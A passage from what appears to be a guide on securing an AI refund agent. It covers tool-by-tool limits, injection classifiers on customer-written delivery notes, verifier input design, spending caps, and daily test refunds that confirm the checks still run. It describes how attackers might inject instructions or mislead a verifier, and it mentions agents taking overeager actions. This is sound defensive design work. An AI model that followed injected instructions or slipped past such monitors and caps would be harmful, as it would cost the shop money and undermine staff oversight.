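The shop can record the time, tool, rule, verdict, guard version and a reference to the order, without the text of the call. ChannelGuard's decision records similarly list the gate, the similarity score, the matching attack phrase and the action. Staff will still need the full text of some calls to judge whether the blocks were right. A small sample with restricted access and a deletion date should be enough.

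### A layout for the refund agent

The shop can now assign limits and checks to each tool. The dollar amounts are examples.

| Point in the loop | Limits in code | Check | After an alarm | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` call | Only the signed-in customer's orders | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| `get_order` result | Only the fields the agent needs, with placeholders for contact and card details | Injection classifier on delivery notes | Remove the notes and continue | Remove the notes |
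| `issue_refund` call | Original card or gift card on the account, no more than the price paid less earlier refunds, $2,000 a day in total | Verifier with the refund policy | Send a remediation, then call staff after three blocks | Hold for staff |
| `issue_refund` call above $200 | Same | Verifier, then a member of staff | Staff decide | Hold for staff |
| `send_email` call | Recipient from the order only | PII filter and small guard model on the body | Mask personal data, or ask the agent to rewrite abuse | Send a fixed message |
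| Reply to the customer | No tool access | Same as email, plus a comparison with the refund record | Mask or rewrite | Send a fixed message |

The order lookup changes nothing, and a permission rule can decide exactly whether to allow it, so using a model to check the call would add delay and mistakes. The result needs a check because it includes delivery notes, which strangers can write in. The agent can usually handle a refund without the notes, so removing them does little harm even if the alarm is false.

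For the refund, the code check runs first because it can compare cards and amounts without error, and a refund that fails it doesn't need to go to the verifier. The verifier checks what code can't, mainly whether the customer confirmed the amount. Either check can block the refund, because they look for different errors and the code should raise few false alarms. Adding a standard guard model would cause false alarms and bring little benefit.

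The verifier's input should be chosen carefully. *ScopeJudge* (2026) notes that more context can make a judge more accurate, but also costs more and gives attackers more places to mislead it. Claude Code's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic found that adding the agent's own text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But adding facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, reduced the miss rate on a set of outside attacks from 12% to 7%.

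The shop can follow both findings. Its code would give the verifier the conversation, the price, the cards on file and any earlier refunds, all from fields that customers can't edit, and would leave out the delivery notes. The cards can appear as numbered placeholders.

A PII filter and a guard model can check the email and the reply side by side, because they detect different problems and both run quickly. The filter's false alarms are less disruptive than the verifier's, since masking a card number doesn't interrupt the conversation. The reply should also be compared with the refund record, because neither the filter nor the guard model would detect a reply that reports a refund the shop never paid.

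The limits in code matter most when every detector fails. If an attacker fooled the agent and the verifier all day, the shop would lose at most $2,000, and the money could go only to cards and accounts already on file. A detector can't guarantee this, whatever its recall. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the payroll company Gusto similarly uses a proxy to restrict what its agents may do before auto mode judges any action.

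Limits can also block legitimate work. A faulty batch of boots could lead to more than $2,000 of valid refunds in a morning, so reaching the cap should alert staff, who can raise it. The agent should have no tool that changes the cap, and the payment key should stay off any machine where the agent can run commands.

The shop also needs to know that the checks are running, because a lack of alarms could mean either that there were no violations or that the checks have stopped. Each morning, the shop can send a forbidden test refund through the system, using a payment service that moves no real money, and enable the refund tool only after the block appears in the log.
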